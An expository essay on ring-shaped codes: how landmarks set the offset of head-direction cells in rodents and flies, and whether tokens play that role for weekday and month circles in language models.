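# What fixes the content of ring-shaped codes: landmarks for head direction, tokens for weekdays and months

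## Head-direction cells, ring-shaped codes and the problem of content

A head-direction cell is a neuron that fires most when an animal's head points in one particular horizontal direction, wherever the animal is. A population of these cells forms a ring-shaped code because each direction has its own pattern of activity, and the patterns form a closed loop over a full turn. Neuroscientists have known of these cells in rats since 1984. More recently, researchers have found rings inside language models whose points follow the days of the week or the months of the year. In both cases, the shape of the ring alone does not determine what its points stand for.

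A standard experiment shows why it is hard to say what a head-direction cell stands for. A rat walks about a grey cylinder, 76 centimetres across, looking for food pellets. A white card on the wall is the only landmark, and a curtain round the cylinder hides the rest of the room. An electrode in the rat's brain picks up a cell that fires rapidly when the rat faces east and almost stops firing when the head turns more than about 45 degrees away. The experimenter takes the rat out, moves the card a quarter of the way round the wall, and puts the rat back. Now the same cell fires when the rat faces north. We cannot tell from the recording whether the cell used to stand for east and now stands for north, or stood all along for a direction relative to the card.

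### The cells and their discovery

James Ranck, a physiologist in Brooklyn, found the first head-direction cell by accident on 15 January 1984. According to Dudchenko, Wood and Smith (2019), in *A new perspective on the head direction cell system and spatial behavior*, he meant to record from the subiculum, but the electrodes ended up in the adjacent postsubiculum. A conference abstract followed that year, but the first full papers appeared only in 1990. *The Discovery of Head Direction Cells* (Taube, 2025) attributes the delay to a colleague, Robert Muller, who persuaded Ranck to wait for a video system that could measure head direction properly.

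*Head-Direction Cells Recorded from the Postsubiculum in Freely Moving Rats. I* (Taube, Muller and Ranck, 1990) gave the first quantitative description of head-direction cells. The team used a system that tracked a red light above the rat's nose and a green light eight centimetres behind it, sixty times a second, and a computer calculated the direction of the head from the two positions. Of 239 cells from 16 rats, 61 were head-direction cells, and the team analysed 24 of these in detail. Each fired most in a single preferred direction, and its firing rate fell off in a roughly straight line on either side. Peak rates ran from about 6 to 115 spikes a second, while the background rate averaged less than one. The firing did not depend on whether the rat was eating, grooming, running or sitting still, or on which way its trunk pointed.

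The preferred directions of the 24 cells are spread evenly over the full circle, so the population covers every heading. Each cell also kept the same preferred direction throughout the cylinder. Arrows drawn in that direction from different spots on the floor were parallel. If the cell had simply responded to the sight of the card, the arrows would have converged on one point. The cells behave like a compass in this respect, but Muller, Ranck and Taube (1996), in *Head direction cells*, rule out a magnetic explanation because the preferred directions turn when the card does.

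Researchers have since recorded head-direction cells in mice, chinchillas, bats and macaques, and have indirect evidence for them in humans. Fruit flies have neurons that serve a similar function.

### The bump and the ring attractor

In the rat, the ring appears only when one arranges the head-direction cells on paper in the order of their preferred directions. Neighbouring cells in the brain need not have similar preferred directions. Taube's team twice recorded two head-direction cells on the same electrode, and the pairs' preferred directions were 96 and 150 degrees apart. On the ring, the cells active at any moment form a single patch, called the bump, which moves round as the animal turns. In the fly, the ring is also anatomical. Seelig and Jayaraman, in *Neural dynamics for landmark orientation and angular path integration*, imaged neurons whose branches tile a doughnut-shaped structure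 in the centre of the brain while the fly walked on a ball in front of a virtual landscape.

The leading explanation of the bump is a ring attractor, a network whose connections maintain a single bump and let it sit at any point on the ring. According to Cullen and Taube (2017), in *Our sense of direction*, cells with similar preferred directions excite one another, and cells with opposite ones inhibit one another. Once activity has started, it can sustain itself without further input. Skaggs, Knierim and colleagues, in *A Model of the Neural Basis of the Rat's Sense of Direction*, add that the pattern of connections has to look the same from every point on the ring. If it departed far from that symmetry, the bump would drift towards a few positions and stay there.

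To be useful for navigation, the bump must persist and also move by the right amount when the head turns. In the model of Skaggs and colleagues, "rotation cells" move the bump, with one set for left turns and one for right. Each rotation cell receives input from the head-direction cell at its own position on the ring and from the vestibular system, the balance organs of the inner ear and the nerve pathways that start there. It fires only when both inputs arrive together. When the rat turns right, the vestibular signal for right turns switches on, and the right-turn rotation cells at the bump become active. These excite the head-direction cells just to the right of the bump, which shifts the bump that way. The bump then activates the rotation cells at its new position, which shift it further, and this continues until the turn ends. A faster turn produces a stronger vestibular signal, which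 moves the bump faster. If the strength of the rotation cells' excitation is set correctly, the bump moves through the same angle as the head.

Rats' head-direction cells keep their tuning for some time in complete darkness, though errors build up. If the bump moved two per cent too far on every turn, ten full turns in the same direction would produce an error of 72 degrees.

There is good evidence for the main parts of this account. In flies, Kim, Rouault and colleagues (2017), in *Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain*, used light-activated neurons to overwrite the existing bump with an artificial one. The circuit then maintained the artificial bump, as a ring attractor should. In rats, Taube, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *The head-direction signal is generated from two types of head direction cells*, report that two brainstem nuclei contain some head-direction cells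 that are also sensitive to turning speed and others that are not. Models of the updating require cells that combine direction and turning speed.

The source of the turning signal is less clear than the model suggests. Damage to the vestibular organs of the inner ear abolishes directional firing in the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain. But Cullen and Taube point out that many neurons at the first vestibular stage in monkeys respond about 70 per cent less when the animal turns its own head than when something else turns it, so their signal seems a poor basis for tracking ordinary movement. Other sources probably help, such as copies of the motor commands and feedback from the muscles. Rats' head-direction cells keep the same preferred directions when the rats walk from a familiar place into a new one, but not when an experimenter wheels them there on a cart. Cullen and Taube's review left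 open how the brain combines these signals.

### The offset

The relation between the ring and the world comes down to one short equation. Give each cell a position on the ring, in degrees, and let b, the bump angle, be the position of the centre of the bump. Let h be the heading, the direction the animal faces, measured from some direction the experimenter chooses. Muller and colleagues used three o'clock in the view of an overhead camera, and north would do as well. Then

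b = h + φ

where φ is a constant called the offset, and all angles start again at zero after 360 degrees. The offset says which ring position goes with which heading.

Suppose the offset φ is 40 degrees. The cell at ring position 100 fires most when the bump is centred on 100, which happens when the animal's heading is 60 degrees, so 60 is the cell's preferred direction. If the experimenter then turns the card by 90 degrees, the preferred direction moves to 150 and the offset becomes 100 − 150 = −50, or 310 degrees. The preferred direction of a second cell, at ring position 190, moves from 150 to 240, so the gap between the two cells stays the same. Real cells behave like this. In every study that Skaggs and colleagues knew of, anything that shifted the preferred direction of one head-direction cell shifted that of a simultaneously recorded cell by the same amount. Taube, Muller and Ranck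 (1990), in *Head-direction cells recorded from the postsubiculum in freely moving rats. II*, concluded that moving the card appears to change only the cells' reference direction.

To call the offset arbitrary is to say that the ring works equally well whatever its value. A clock with no numerals on its face is a fair comparison. Its hand can keep perfect time, and nobody can read the hour from it until someone says which point is twelve. The turning mechanism makes the same point in mathematics. Turning signals carry a rate, so what they secure is that the bump and the head move at equal speed:

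db/dt = dh/dt

Integrating both sides gives b = h + φ, where the constant of integration φ is the value of b − h when the process began. Turning signals can therefore preserve an offset but not determine its value.

Something outside the ring has to set and maintain the offset, a process called anchoring. Cullen and Taube also distinguish the directional signal from its anchoring to a source. *Flexible cue anchoring strategies enable stable head direction coding*, a study of sighted and blind mice, supports this distinction. It found that once the animals lost both visual and olfactory input, the bump drifted without regard to the true direction of the head, while the ring itself stayed intact. *Population dynamics of head-direction neurons during drift and reorientation* contrasts a magnetic compass, which has the same reference everywhere, with the head-direction system, which has no universal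 reference frame and anchors to local cues.

An offset can be arbitrary and still be stable. In a 2026 study from Adrien Peyrache's laboratory in Montreal, described in The Transmitter's *Head direction cells stably orient mice to outside world*, mice visited a new enclosure once. Their cells took up new preferred directions there, and had the same ones when the mice returned four weeks later. Pairs of cells kept their relation to each other throughout. The analysis left out cells that lost their response from one day to the next, so it may understate how much the system changes.

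### Content, structural correspondence and consumers

A state's content is what it represents, which determines when the state is correct. Suppose a rat has spent several minutes in the dark and its bump has slipped by 30 degrees. The rat faces east, but the active cells are those that used to fire when it faced 30 degrees north of east. The state is mistaken if its content is "facing 30 degrees north of east". But if its content is only "facing whatever direction goes with this bump position at the moment", it cannot be mistaken, and it is hard to see what calling it a representation adds. Anyone who assigns content to the bump must say which offset between bump position and heading is correct.

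A structural correspondence is a mapping under which relations among internal states match relations among the things represented. For example, two bump positions 90 degrees apart on the ring correspond to two headings 90 degrees apart in the room. This holds both before and after the card moves, because subtracting one bump angle from another cancels φ. The correspondence is therefore good evidence that the ring has to do with direction, but no evidence about which point on it represents east.

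A consumer is the later circuit or process that reads a representation and acts on it. Muller and colleagues proposed one for the rat. In their proposal, certain cells store the direction from each place to the next as the animal learns its way around. When the rat follows a route, its brain compares the stored direction with the current one from the head-direction cells, and the rat turns until the two agree. With a consumer like this, a slipped bump makes the rat walk the wrong way.

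The proposal had no experimental support, as its authors said, and the behavioural evidence is still mixed. Dudchenko and colleagues found that damage to the head-direction circuit mostly causes modest impairments. Rats with lesions of the dorsal tegmental nucleus, an early stage of the circuit, are worse at returning home after searching for food but still do better than chance. Only about one neuron in eight there is a head-direction cell, so the loss of other cells may explain part of the deficit. Neuroscientists understand the rat's ring-shaped code much better than they understand what uses it.

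### Circles in language models

A language model works on tokens, which are units of text such as the word Monday. Its input weights, a table of numbers learned in training, turn each token into a long list of numbers. Many layers of computation then transform that list, and the numbers at each stage are called activations. The output weights turn the last activations into a score for every token the model can write, and a token with a higher score is more likely to come next.

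The activations for a token are a list of numbers, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension per number. Researchers have found planes in this space on which the points for the seven weekday names lie roughly on a circle in calendar order, with Sunday next to Monday. This is a weekday circle, and a month circle is the same arrangement for the twelve month names.

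These circles raise the same question as the rat's ring, but a weekday circle seems to come with labels, whereas no part of a ring attractor is marked "east". The circle seems labelled because the input weights lead from the token Monday to a particular point, and the output weights lead from points back to tokens. We can call this tie "token anchoring". The claim that tokens do for the circle what the white card does for the rat is about mechanism, so it needs the kind of evidence that the card experiments supplied.

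To interpret a ring-shaped code, we have to establish what each point represents and give evidence for it. We first count the interpretations that the ring's shape leaves open, then rotate the cues, find the mechanism that sets the zero point, and examine how later circuits use the ring. We need these results before we can use a theory of content to determine which facts fix what the points represent, and whether the same answer applies to tokens as to landmarks.

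## What a ring leaves undetermined: rotation, reflection and the number of turns

If we write b = h + φ, only the offset φ is undetermined, because we have assumed that the bump moves round the ring in the same direction as the head turns and goes round exactly once for each full turn of the animal. The shape of the ring does not establish either assumption.

### Rotation, reflection and winding number

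A symmetry of a figure rearranges its points without changing any distance between them. The symmetries of a circle are rotations about its centre through any angle and reflections in any line through its centre. Suppose a recording gives the bump positions 20, 50 and 110 degrees. Adding 30 to each rotates them to 50, 80 and 140, and reversing the sign of each reflects them to 340, 310 and 250. In all three lists the positions are 30, 60 and 90 degrees apart, so someone who knows only how far apart the activity patterns are cannot choose between the lists. Knowing the order of events in time does not help much, because a mirrored recording of the bump would look like a recording of an animal that made every turn the other way.

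A more general equation allows for this:

b = kh + φ

Here k is a positive or negative whole number. It must be whole because a full turn leaves the animal facing the same way, so the bump must return to the same place, which requires k × 360 to be a multiple of 360. The sign of k is the handedness of the mapping and its size is the winding number. With the earlier offset of 40 degrees and a heading of 60, the bump sits at 100 if k is 1. If k is −1, it sits at −20, or 340, and moves anticlockwise when the animal turns clockwise. If k is 2, it sits at 160 both for this heading and for the opposite one, 240, because opposite headings always share a bump position when the winding number is two. A real bump may move a little faster over some headings and slower over others, but this does not change its winding number.

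Whoever draws the rat's ring on paper chooses its zero point and whether it runs clockwise or counterclockwise, but the fly's ring is anatomical, so the direction the bump travels around it is a property of the animal.

Saying that a ring's content is "fixed up to a rotation" therefore assumes that k is 1. Saying "up to rotation and reflection" still assumes a single turn, in either direction. Both assumptions need checking, because experimenters have produced reversed and doubled mappings.

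Software that looks for rings usually makes the same assumption because it is the simplest. *Selecting Interpretable Circular Coordinates from Data* (Grande and Meilă, 2026) describes a method that takes a loop in a data set and a list of candidate angles, and picks the candidate that best explains the loop. Grande and Meilă tested it on an artificial noisy circle with a known angle θ, and included 2θ and 3θ among the candidates. With 2θ, opposite points of the loop get the same angle, because the angle goes round twice while the data go round once. All three candidates account for the loop, so the loop itself does not require choosing the smoothest one, though that is a sensible preference. The method chose θ because it has the least "energy", a measure of how steeply an angle changes from one data point to the next. The energies of 2θ and 3θ were about four and nine times as high, as expected,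 since energy grows with the square of the steepness.

### Counting the assignments for weekdays and months

There are 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 5,040 ways to assign the seven weekdays to seven points, one day to each. Suppose the points are evenly spaced around a ring, and neighbouring days must be on neighbouring points. Monday can go on any of the seven points and Tuesday on either of the two beside it, after which every later day has only one possible place. That leaves 7 × 2 = 14 assignments, or seven if something outside the ring establishes which way round the week runs. For the twelve months, the same reasoning leaves 24 assignments out of 479,001,600.

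Grande and Meilă showed with real neurons that the shape can determine the order of cells round a ring. From recordings of a mouse's postsubiculum, they chose seven head-direction cells whose preferred directions cover the circle, and treated the order of the cells as unknown. Seven cells have 5,040 ÷ 14 = 360 possible orders round a ring, if one ignores the seven possible starting points and the two directions. The method picked the correct order from the neural activity alone. It could not have chosen among the 14 assignments that share that order, because all of them fit the activity equally well.

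The number of possible assignments depends on which relation has to match. If we require only that each day be the same number of points round the ring from the day before, steps of two, three or more points are also allowed, and there are 6 × 7 = 42 possible assignments. With a step of two, the days appear around the ring in the order Monday, Friday, Tuesday, Saturday, Wednesday, Sunday, Thursday. Going through the week once then takes us round the ring twice, which is a winding number of two in a finite setting. A step of two fails for the months because January and July would land on the same point.

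A larger sample cannot reduce the 14 to one, as Xu and Kanan (2026) prove in *More Data Cannot Break a Symmetry*. Their proof concerns the usual way of matching two sets of items without labels, which is to try different pairings and score each by how much the distances in one set differ from those in the other. A symmetry leaves every distance unchanged, so it leaves the score unchanged too. This method can therefore at best narrow the pairings to a group of equally good ones, however much data went into the distances.

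Their simulations support this. They gave a matching program nine evenly spaced points on a ring and increased the number of fresh starts allowed from 5 to 320, but the average error barely changed. In 300 runs, every answer was an exact rotation or reflection of the right one. Nine irregularly placed points with the same amount of noise did not cause this problem, even with few starts. Sampling the ring more densely does not help either. Xu and Kanan found that evenly spaced hues were just as ambiguous with 72 colours as with six.

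### How uneven spacing helps

Uneven spacing can leave fewer symmetries. Seven evenly spaced points, about 51 degrees apart, have 14. If one gap is 72 degrees and the other six are 48, any rotation short of a full turn moves the wide gap, so it doesn't preserve the spacing. The reflection that swaps the two points on either side of the wide gap still does. That leaves two symmetries, this reflection and the identity, which keeps every point in place. If the gaps are instead 72, 60, 48, 48, 48, 48 and 36 degrees clockwise, then anticlockwise from the widest gap they are 72, 36, 48, 48, 48, 48 and 60. The two sequences differ, so no reflection preserves the spacing and only the identity remains.

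To use this to identify weekdays, we need to know how the weekdays are spaced. Suppose we measure independently how the days differ and find 72 degrees between Friday and Saturday, 60 between Saturday and Sunday, 36 between Thursday and Friday, and 48 between all other neighbours. Then exactly one assignment fits, with Friday and Saturday on either side of the widest gap and the week running clockwise. If the days are evenly spaced, as they are in calendar time, all 14 assignments fit equally badly. If the days are unevenly spaced but in a different pattern from the points, the best-fitting assignment may well be wrong.

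The differences must also be larger than the measurement errors. In the example, the closest rival is a mirror image that puts Friday and Saturday on either side of the 60-degree gap and Saturday and Sunday on either side of the 72-degree gap. It differs from the measured ring by only 12 degrees at each of four gaps, so if the measurements are uncertain by 10 degrees or so, the choice between the two is unreliable. A ring spaced by the lengths of the months would have no symmetry, because February is short and the longer months do not alternate perfectly. However, the difference between 28 and 31 days is only three degrees on the ring, and telling the ring from its mirror image depends on differences of one degree.

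Syrota, Lopez I Serrano and colleagues (2026), in *Identifiable alignment of unpaired representations*, prove a general version of this result. They ask when the internal states of two models trained on the same kind of data can be matched without knowing which states belong to the same item. The match is unique if and only if no rearrangement of the data, apart from leaving everything in place, preserves both the distances and how common each kind of item is. Frequencies, like distances, can therefore break a symmetry. Suppose a rat spends most of its time facing a food tray and a fair amount facing a door a quarter-turn to the right. The most common bump position probably corresponds to the tray, and the second most common indicates which direction around the ring corresponds to a right turn. This inference requires knowledge of the rat's habits from outside the ring.

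Syrota and colleagues prove that an asymmetry of any size is enough, and they show that exact symmetry is the exception. However, their theorem assumes that both models assign the same distance to every pair of items, and it applies when the distances and frequencies are known perfectly. An experimenter with a few noisy recordings needs a much larger asymmetry.

How much larger depends on the case. Human judgements of nine evenly spaced hues were quite uneven. In Xu and Kanan's analysis, rotating the colours disturbed the judged distances far more than the distances in a standard computer model of colour, and with enough search the program matched the judgements correctly every time. Xu and Kanan also took 93 sets of activations from artificial vision models, split each set in two and matched the halves. With the same nine hues, three-quarters of the matches put at least half the colours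 far from their proper places. With nine colours chosen to avoid symmetry, only two per cent of the matches were that bad, though barely more than half were entirely correct.

A good ring attractor has few clues of this kind, because the evenness that keeps its bump of activity from drifting also makes its points hard to tell apart. In the mouse thalamus, equal distances along the ring of activity correspond closely to equal changes in head direction. We would have to measure a model's weekday circle to know whether it is uneven enough to help.

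### Recovering a heading without labels

In *Decoding of neural data using cohomological feature extraction*, Rybakken, Baas and Dunn (2017) directly tested how much can be learned from the ring alone, using recordings from the thalamus and postsubiculum of seven freely moving mice. They treated the firing rates of all the neurons at one moment as the coordinates of a point, so each recording became a cloud of points. To find a ring in such a cloud, one can imagine a ball around each point and let the balls grow until they merge. Accidental gaps close quickly, but the hole in the middle of a true ring stays open over a wide range of ball sizes. They found a lasting hole and assigned each moment an angle based on its point's position around the hole.

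They compared the decoded angle with the tracked head direction only at the end, and the two matched well. In one mouse they also found 90 short episodes, averaging about two seconds, in which the decoded angle explained the firing better than the tracked heading did. The animal's internal heading may have differed from its actual heading at those moments. They also considered that the neurons might follow something close to head direction, such as gaze or body direction.

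Another method is to fit a closed curve through the cloud and use distance along the curve as the angle. The cloud does not determine where to start measuring or which way to go, so the analyst has to choose both. For the thalamic recordings, the resulting angle closely matches the measured one once the analyst has shifted the starting point (the offset) and, if necessary, reversed the direction (the handedness). If the bump had gone round twice for each turn of the head, the decoded angle would have changed twice as fast as the measured one. The analyst does not need to rescale the angle, which confirms that the winding number is one.

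Rubin, Sheintuch and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing neural correlates of behavior without behavioral measurements*, reached the same result by a different method. They placed each neuron on the ring using only its activity during dreaming sleep, when the mouse's head is still, then used those positions to decode the same mouse's heading when it was awake. They also matched the rings of two mice and used the first mouse's labels to decode the second's heading. In both cases, the decoded heading was correct only up to rotation and reflection. *Local origin of excitatory–inhibitory tuning equivalence in a cortical network*, a later study of the mouse postsubiculum, found that the neurons' tuning to the decoded angle was equivalent to their tuning to the measured heading.

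If we know that the winding number k is one, knowing the true heading at a single moment leaves two possibilities, one for each handedness. A second known heading decides between them, unless it is the same as the first or directly opposite. Two labels are also enough for seven evenly spaced weekdays, and for the months unless the two lie opposite each other, as January and July do. The winding number is harder to determine from isolated moments. If the animal turns by 90 degrees and the bump moves by 90 degrees, k could be 1, 5 or −3. To tell which, we have to follow the bump through the turn.

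### Two ways to rotate a ring

Whether a rotation affects the animal depends on whether we rotate only the labels of the ring positions or the bump itself. Suppose a rat steers by stored directions, as Muller and colleagues proposed, and has stored ring position 100 for its nest. If we add 90 to the label of every ring position, the stored direction becomes 190, and so does the bump position at which the rat stops turning. The rat still walks to its nest, because we have changed only our description. But if we shift the bump itself by 90 degrees and leave the stored direction at 100, the rat walks off at a right angle to its path home.

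The same distinction holds in a network of numbers. Let x be the list of activations and w the weights of a later unit that reads them, so that the unit's input is w · x, the sum of the products of matching entries. A rotation Q of the whole space of activations preserves all such sums if we apply it to both lists:

(Qw) · (Qx) = w · x

If we rotate the activations and leave the weights alone, the unit receives w · (Qx), which generally differs from w · x. A full re-description must also adjust the weights that write the activations. If we rotated a language model's weekday circle and the surrounding weights together, the model would produce the same text, but if we rotated only the circle, it could answer a question about Monday with the answer for Thursday.

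Researchers who compare networks often want to ignore differences in how the same representation is described. *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* (2026) treats two sets of activations as equivalent if a rotation or reflection of the activation space turns one into the other. This is reasonable for comparing shapes, but it also discards the ring's relation to its fixed inputs and outputs, through which the zero point has its effect.

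Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, study codes in which neurons divide the range of possible stimuli between them. When the stimuli are symmetrical, equally good codes can differ by a free angle even though no simple rotation of the activity turns one into the other. The codes may then look different when their distances are compared. Ignoring the free angle generally requires knowing the space of stimuli, which the activity alone does not provide.

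### Newman's objection and the ring

Philosophers have discussed a much more severe version of this problem. In 1927 Bertrand Russell argued that we know only the structure of the unperceived world. Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, replied that this would amount to knowing almost nothing. On the definition he took from Russell, two systems have the same structure if we can pair their members one to one so that a relation holds in one system exactly when the corresponding relation holds in the other. Newman's example of a ring is a society of four people in which A knows B, B knows C, C knows D and D knows A, and nobody else is acquainted. But we can make a ring out of any four things by listing which pairs count as neighbours, so if we know only that some relation arranges things in a ring, we know only that there are enough of them to form one.

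Newman answered the objection that an arbitrary list of pairs is not a real relation by arguing that real relations are easy to produce too. For instance, if we name the things, "has a name from a different alphabet" is a real relation, and we can choose the names to produce the structure we want. The defender of pure structure must then say that some relations are important and others trivial, but cannot tell which are which, because they know only which things each relation connects. Newman concluded that a claim about structure is informative only if it concerns a definite relation that we can specify independently.

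The same difficulty affects theories that say a state represents whatever it structurally corresponds to. In *Structural Semantics*, Johnson (2002) says that a mental state will always map onto more than one system in the world, and calls this the uniqueness problem. Collins (2009), in *The Nature and Implementation of Representation in Biological Systems*, calls it the non-uniqueness problem and proposes that causal history settles what a state refers to. Philosophers have offered other replies as well.

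A ring's shape leaves two questions open. The first is what the ring represents, since it could correspond to headings, hues, hours on a clock face or notes within an octave. The second is which point on the ring corresponds to which heading. Recordings from head-direction cells help considerably with the first question, but some doubt remains about variables closely related to heading, such as gaze. A method like Grande and Meilă's can choose only among the candidates that someone has thought to supply.

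Once the subject matter is settled, the ring is a mild case of Newman's problem. Isaac (2019) points out in *The Allegory of Isomorphism* that asking whether two systems share a structure makes sense only once the relations that must match are specified. With no relation specified, all 5,040 ways of assigning the seven weekdays to seven points are equally good. If neighbouring days must be at neighbouring points, 14 remain, and they differ only by rotations and reflections. For headings, the relation is the angle between two directions. If the winding number is known to be one, only a rotation angle and a choice of handedness are left undetermined.

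Only 14 assignments of weekdays to points remain, but they leave the day at every point undetermined. Each point stands for Monday in two of them, for Tuesday in two others, and so on through the week.

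## Rotating landmarks to find out what sets the offset

The activity alone does not show what sets the offset, even when we know that a ring follows heading and that the bump goes round once per turn. Experimenters can find out with a cue rotation, in which they turn a landmark in the animal's surroundings by a known angle and measure how far the preferred directions turn with it.

### The procedure

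With a rat, a white card and a round enclosure, the steps are usually these:

1. The rat searches for food with the card in its usual place. For each cell, the experimenter divides the number of spikes in each direction by the time the rat spent facing that way. The peak gives the preferred direction.
2. The experimenter takes the rat out and cleans the floor.
3. The experimenter turns the card by a known angle, often 90 degrees.
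4. The rat goes back in, and the experimenter measures the preferred directions again.
5. The experimenter returns the card to its old place and records a third time.
6. In a separate session, the experimenter takes the card away altogether.

The rat should be outside when the card moves, because a rat that stays inside already has a bump in place. Its turning signals also indicate that it has not turned, which conflicts with the sight of the moved card. Skaggs and colleagues note that when experimenters rotated the landmarks around a stationary rat, cells in the thalamus sometimes followed the landmarks and sometimes kept their old directions.

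Many experimenters also disorient the rat before putting it back. In *The Neural Correlates of Spatial Disorientation in Head Direction Cells*, experimenters rotated unrestrained rats in the dark. The cells lost their directional firing during the rotation and quickly regained it afterwards, even without visual cues, but their preferred directions had shifted by a random angle. So if a disoriented rat's cells line up with the card, the rat cannot simply have carried its heading in from outside.

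The third recording helps rule out drift, because a bump that had slipped by 90 degrees for some other reason would be unlikely to slip back just when the card was returned.

Suppose the offset φ is 25 degrees and the rat sits in the middle of the enclosure. When it faces 60 degrees, the bump is at 85. The experimenter then turns the card by 45 degrees in the direction of increasing heading. The rat must now face 105 degrees to have the same view of the card that it had at 60. If the card sets the offset, the same view gives the same bump position, so the bump is at 85 when the heading is 105. The new offset is 85 − 105 = −20 degrees, which is 25 − 45.

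The same reasoning works for any angle. After the card turns by α, the heading h + α gives the old view of the card and therefore the old bump position, h + φ. The new offset is

(h + φ) − (h + α) = φ − α

If the preferred directions rotate by only a fraction g of the card's rotation α, the new offset is φ − gα. In the example, a shift of 36 degrees would make g equal to 0.8 and the new offset −11 degrees.

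A cue rotation measures the change in the offset, not its value. Experimenters usually label each cell with its preferred direction at baseline, which makes the baseline offset zero by definition. A different labelling would give a different baseline offset, but the change would still be −α.

Rotating landmarks by several angles gives better evidence than rotating them by just one. In *Retrosplenial and postsubicular head direction cells compared during visual landmark discrimination*, each rat arrived in a closed, opaque box and had two to four baseline trials. In the next four to eight trials, the experimenters turned two cards together by 45, 90, 135 or 180 degrees. If the cards fully control the cells, plotting the cells' shift against the cards' turn gives a straight line with a slope of one, which is unlikely to arise by chance.

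### Moving and removing the card

In Taube and colleagues' experiments, the white card covered 100 degrees of the cylinder's wall. When they rotated the card, the cells' preferred directions rotated by nearly the same angle. The cells' peak firing rates and the range of directions over which they fired hardly changed.

The cells still fired directionally after the card was removed, and their peak rates and ranges stayed the same. But their preferred directions were less stable, rotating by at least 24 degrees in 8 of 13 cells.

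If removing the card had left the new preferred directions entirely to chance, each would have had a 48 in 360 chance of falling within 24 degrees of the old one. We would then expect fewer than two such cells out of 13, rather than five. The sample is small, but it suggests that something besides the card often helped preserve the offset. The rats may have brought a sense of direction with them, or used a smell or sound that the team had not removed.

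When the team replaced the cylinder with a rectangular enclosure, the preferred directions of 8 of 10 cells rotated by at least 48 degrees, about as many as expected by chance. In a square enclosure, only 3 of 8 did, compared with about 6 expected by chance. When an experimenter held the rat and moved it around the cylinder, the preferred directions did not change, though 7 of 9 cells had lower peak firing rates.

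The team recorded two pairs of cells simultaneously, and in both pairs the angle between the cells' preferred directions stayed the same after each of these changes. If the card had anchored each cell independently, removing it should have shifted their preferred directions by different amounts.

### Landmarks that rats have experienced as unstable

A landmark's influence may depend on what the animal has learned about it. Skaggs and colleagues describe an experiment, reported by James Knierim and colleagues in 1995, in which rats searched for food in a grey cylinder with one white card. The experimenters disoriented half the rats before each training visit. Relative to the rat's own sense of direction, the card presumably appeared in the same direction every time for the other half, but in a different direction on each visit for the disoriented rats.

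The team then disoriented all the rats before recording, so the two groups differed only in their training. The card had much weaker control over the head-direction cells of the rats that had been disoriented in training. Its influence faded in both groups over repeated recording sessions, but much sooner in those disoriented in training. In a typical session, a cell's preferred direction started at west, rotated to south-south-west over a few minutes, and stayed there. Knierim's team concluded that a visual cue gains strong influence only if the rat has experienced it as stable.

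Results in *The effects of disorientation on visual landmark control* (Dudchenko, Goodridge and Taube, 1997) suggest instead that a landmark may not need a history of stability to control head-direction cells. The rats in this study had also been disoriented, and had learned a maze poorly as a result. The team disoriented them before and after every recording session, yet when it turned the card in the cylinder, the cells' preferred directions turned with the card in 13 of 15 sessions. The cells followed a landmark on the maze in seven of nine sessions.

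The disagreement is probably smaller than it looks. In both experiments, a card could control the cells of a rat that had been repeatedly disoriented. Knierim's result concerns the strength and duration of that control, and a count of successful sessions measures neither well. But the 1997 result is evidence against the claim that stable experience is strictly necessary.

If the experimenter rotates the card and the cells' preferred directions do not rotate with it, landmarks may have no effect on the offset, or the rat may have learned that this card is unreliable. The experimenter has to know the rat's history to tell which.

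### How fast and how completely the bump resets

Comparing preferred directions before and after a rotation shows where the bump ends up, but not how it gets there. In a familiar place, rats' head-direction cells can update their firing as little as 80 milliseconds after the visual scene changes. At that speed, the bump may jump to its new position instead of sliding round the ring.

Zaki Ajabi and colleagues, in *Population dynamics of head-direction neurons during drift and reorientation*, tracked the offset from moment to moment in three mice. Each mouse moved on a small round platform inside a ring of screens showing a single white vertical stripe. The team imaged up to 255 cells in the thalamus at once and trained a decoder to read heading from their baseline activity. In stable conditions, the decoder's median error was about six degrees. The team then hid the stripe for two minutes,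 showed it 90 degrees away for another two, and repeated this four times in each session.

The bump usually moved to match the stripe. Of the 126 dark periods that followed a shifted stripe, the team analyzed the 103 that came after a correct reset. The bump had often drifted in the dark, so the distance it had to travel varied. Its speed also varied. Among resets of 70 to 110 degrees, the team classed 22 as fast and 20 as slow. Some resets took more than 30 seconds.

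The network's total activity helped to predict the speed of a reset. Activity fell after the stripe reappeared, and it fell further in fast resets than in slow ones. Ajabi's team suggests that a weaker bump of activity is easier to move. A model ring attractor with this property distinguished fast resets from slow ones with 71 per cent accuracy.

In these mice the bump always slid through the angles in between, and no second bump appeared. This need not contradict the evidence for jumps in rats. Ajabi's team notes that the mice reset more slowly than earlier work reported, and suggests that differences in behaviour, familiarity or the shape of the apparatus may explain this. The imaging ran at 30 frames a second and the analysis smoothed over several frames, so it could not have resolved an 80-millisecond change. The sliding bump is well established for the slower resets, however.

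Even a complete reset did not erase the earlier offset. When the team showed the rotated stripe for only 20 seconds and then turned it off, the bump moved to match the stripe, then rotated back towards its baseline orientation in the dark. After two minutes with the rotated stripe, this return was much weaker. The animals apparently retained some link between the ring and the parts of their surroundings that had not moved, and longer exposure weakened it. An experimenter who measured the offset just after a 20-second exposure would conclude that the stripe had full control, but might conclude otherwise after a minute or two of darkness.

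The team also rotated the stripe continuously for seven minutes. At the faster speed, three degrees a second, the stripe made three and a half turns, and the bump followed it. When the stripe disappeared, the bump kept rotating in the same direction at a similar speed, and tended to settle as it approached the baseline orientation. A landmark can therefore change how the ring responds to turning, as well as where its zero point lies.

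### Incomplete rotations, leftover cues and double preferred directions

Sometimes the preferred directions follow a landmark only part of the way. *The stimulus control of local enclosures and barriers* describes recordings of 30 head-direction cells in five rats, with three trials for a card and three for a barrier. When the experimenters turned the card by 90 degrees, most cells shifted by about as much. When they turned the barrier, some cells shifted less than it did, including one that followed the card fully but the barrier only slightly.

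Under-rotation has at least two explanations. The bump may settle at a compromise between the landmark that moved and something that did not, or the cells may follow the landmark completely in some sessions and not at all in others. If they turn by 90 degrees in four sessions and not at all in two, the average is 60 degrees, even though no session shows that shift. Experimenters should therefore report each session separately.

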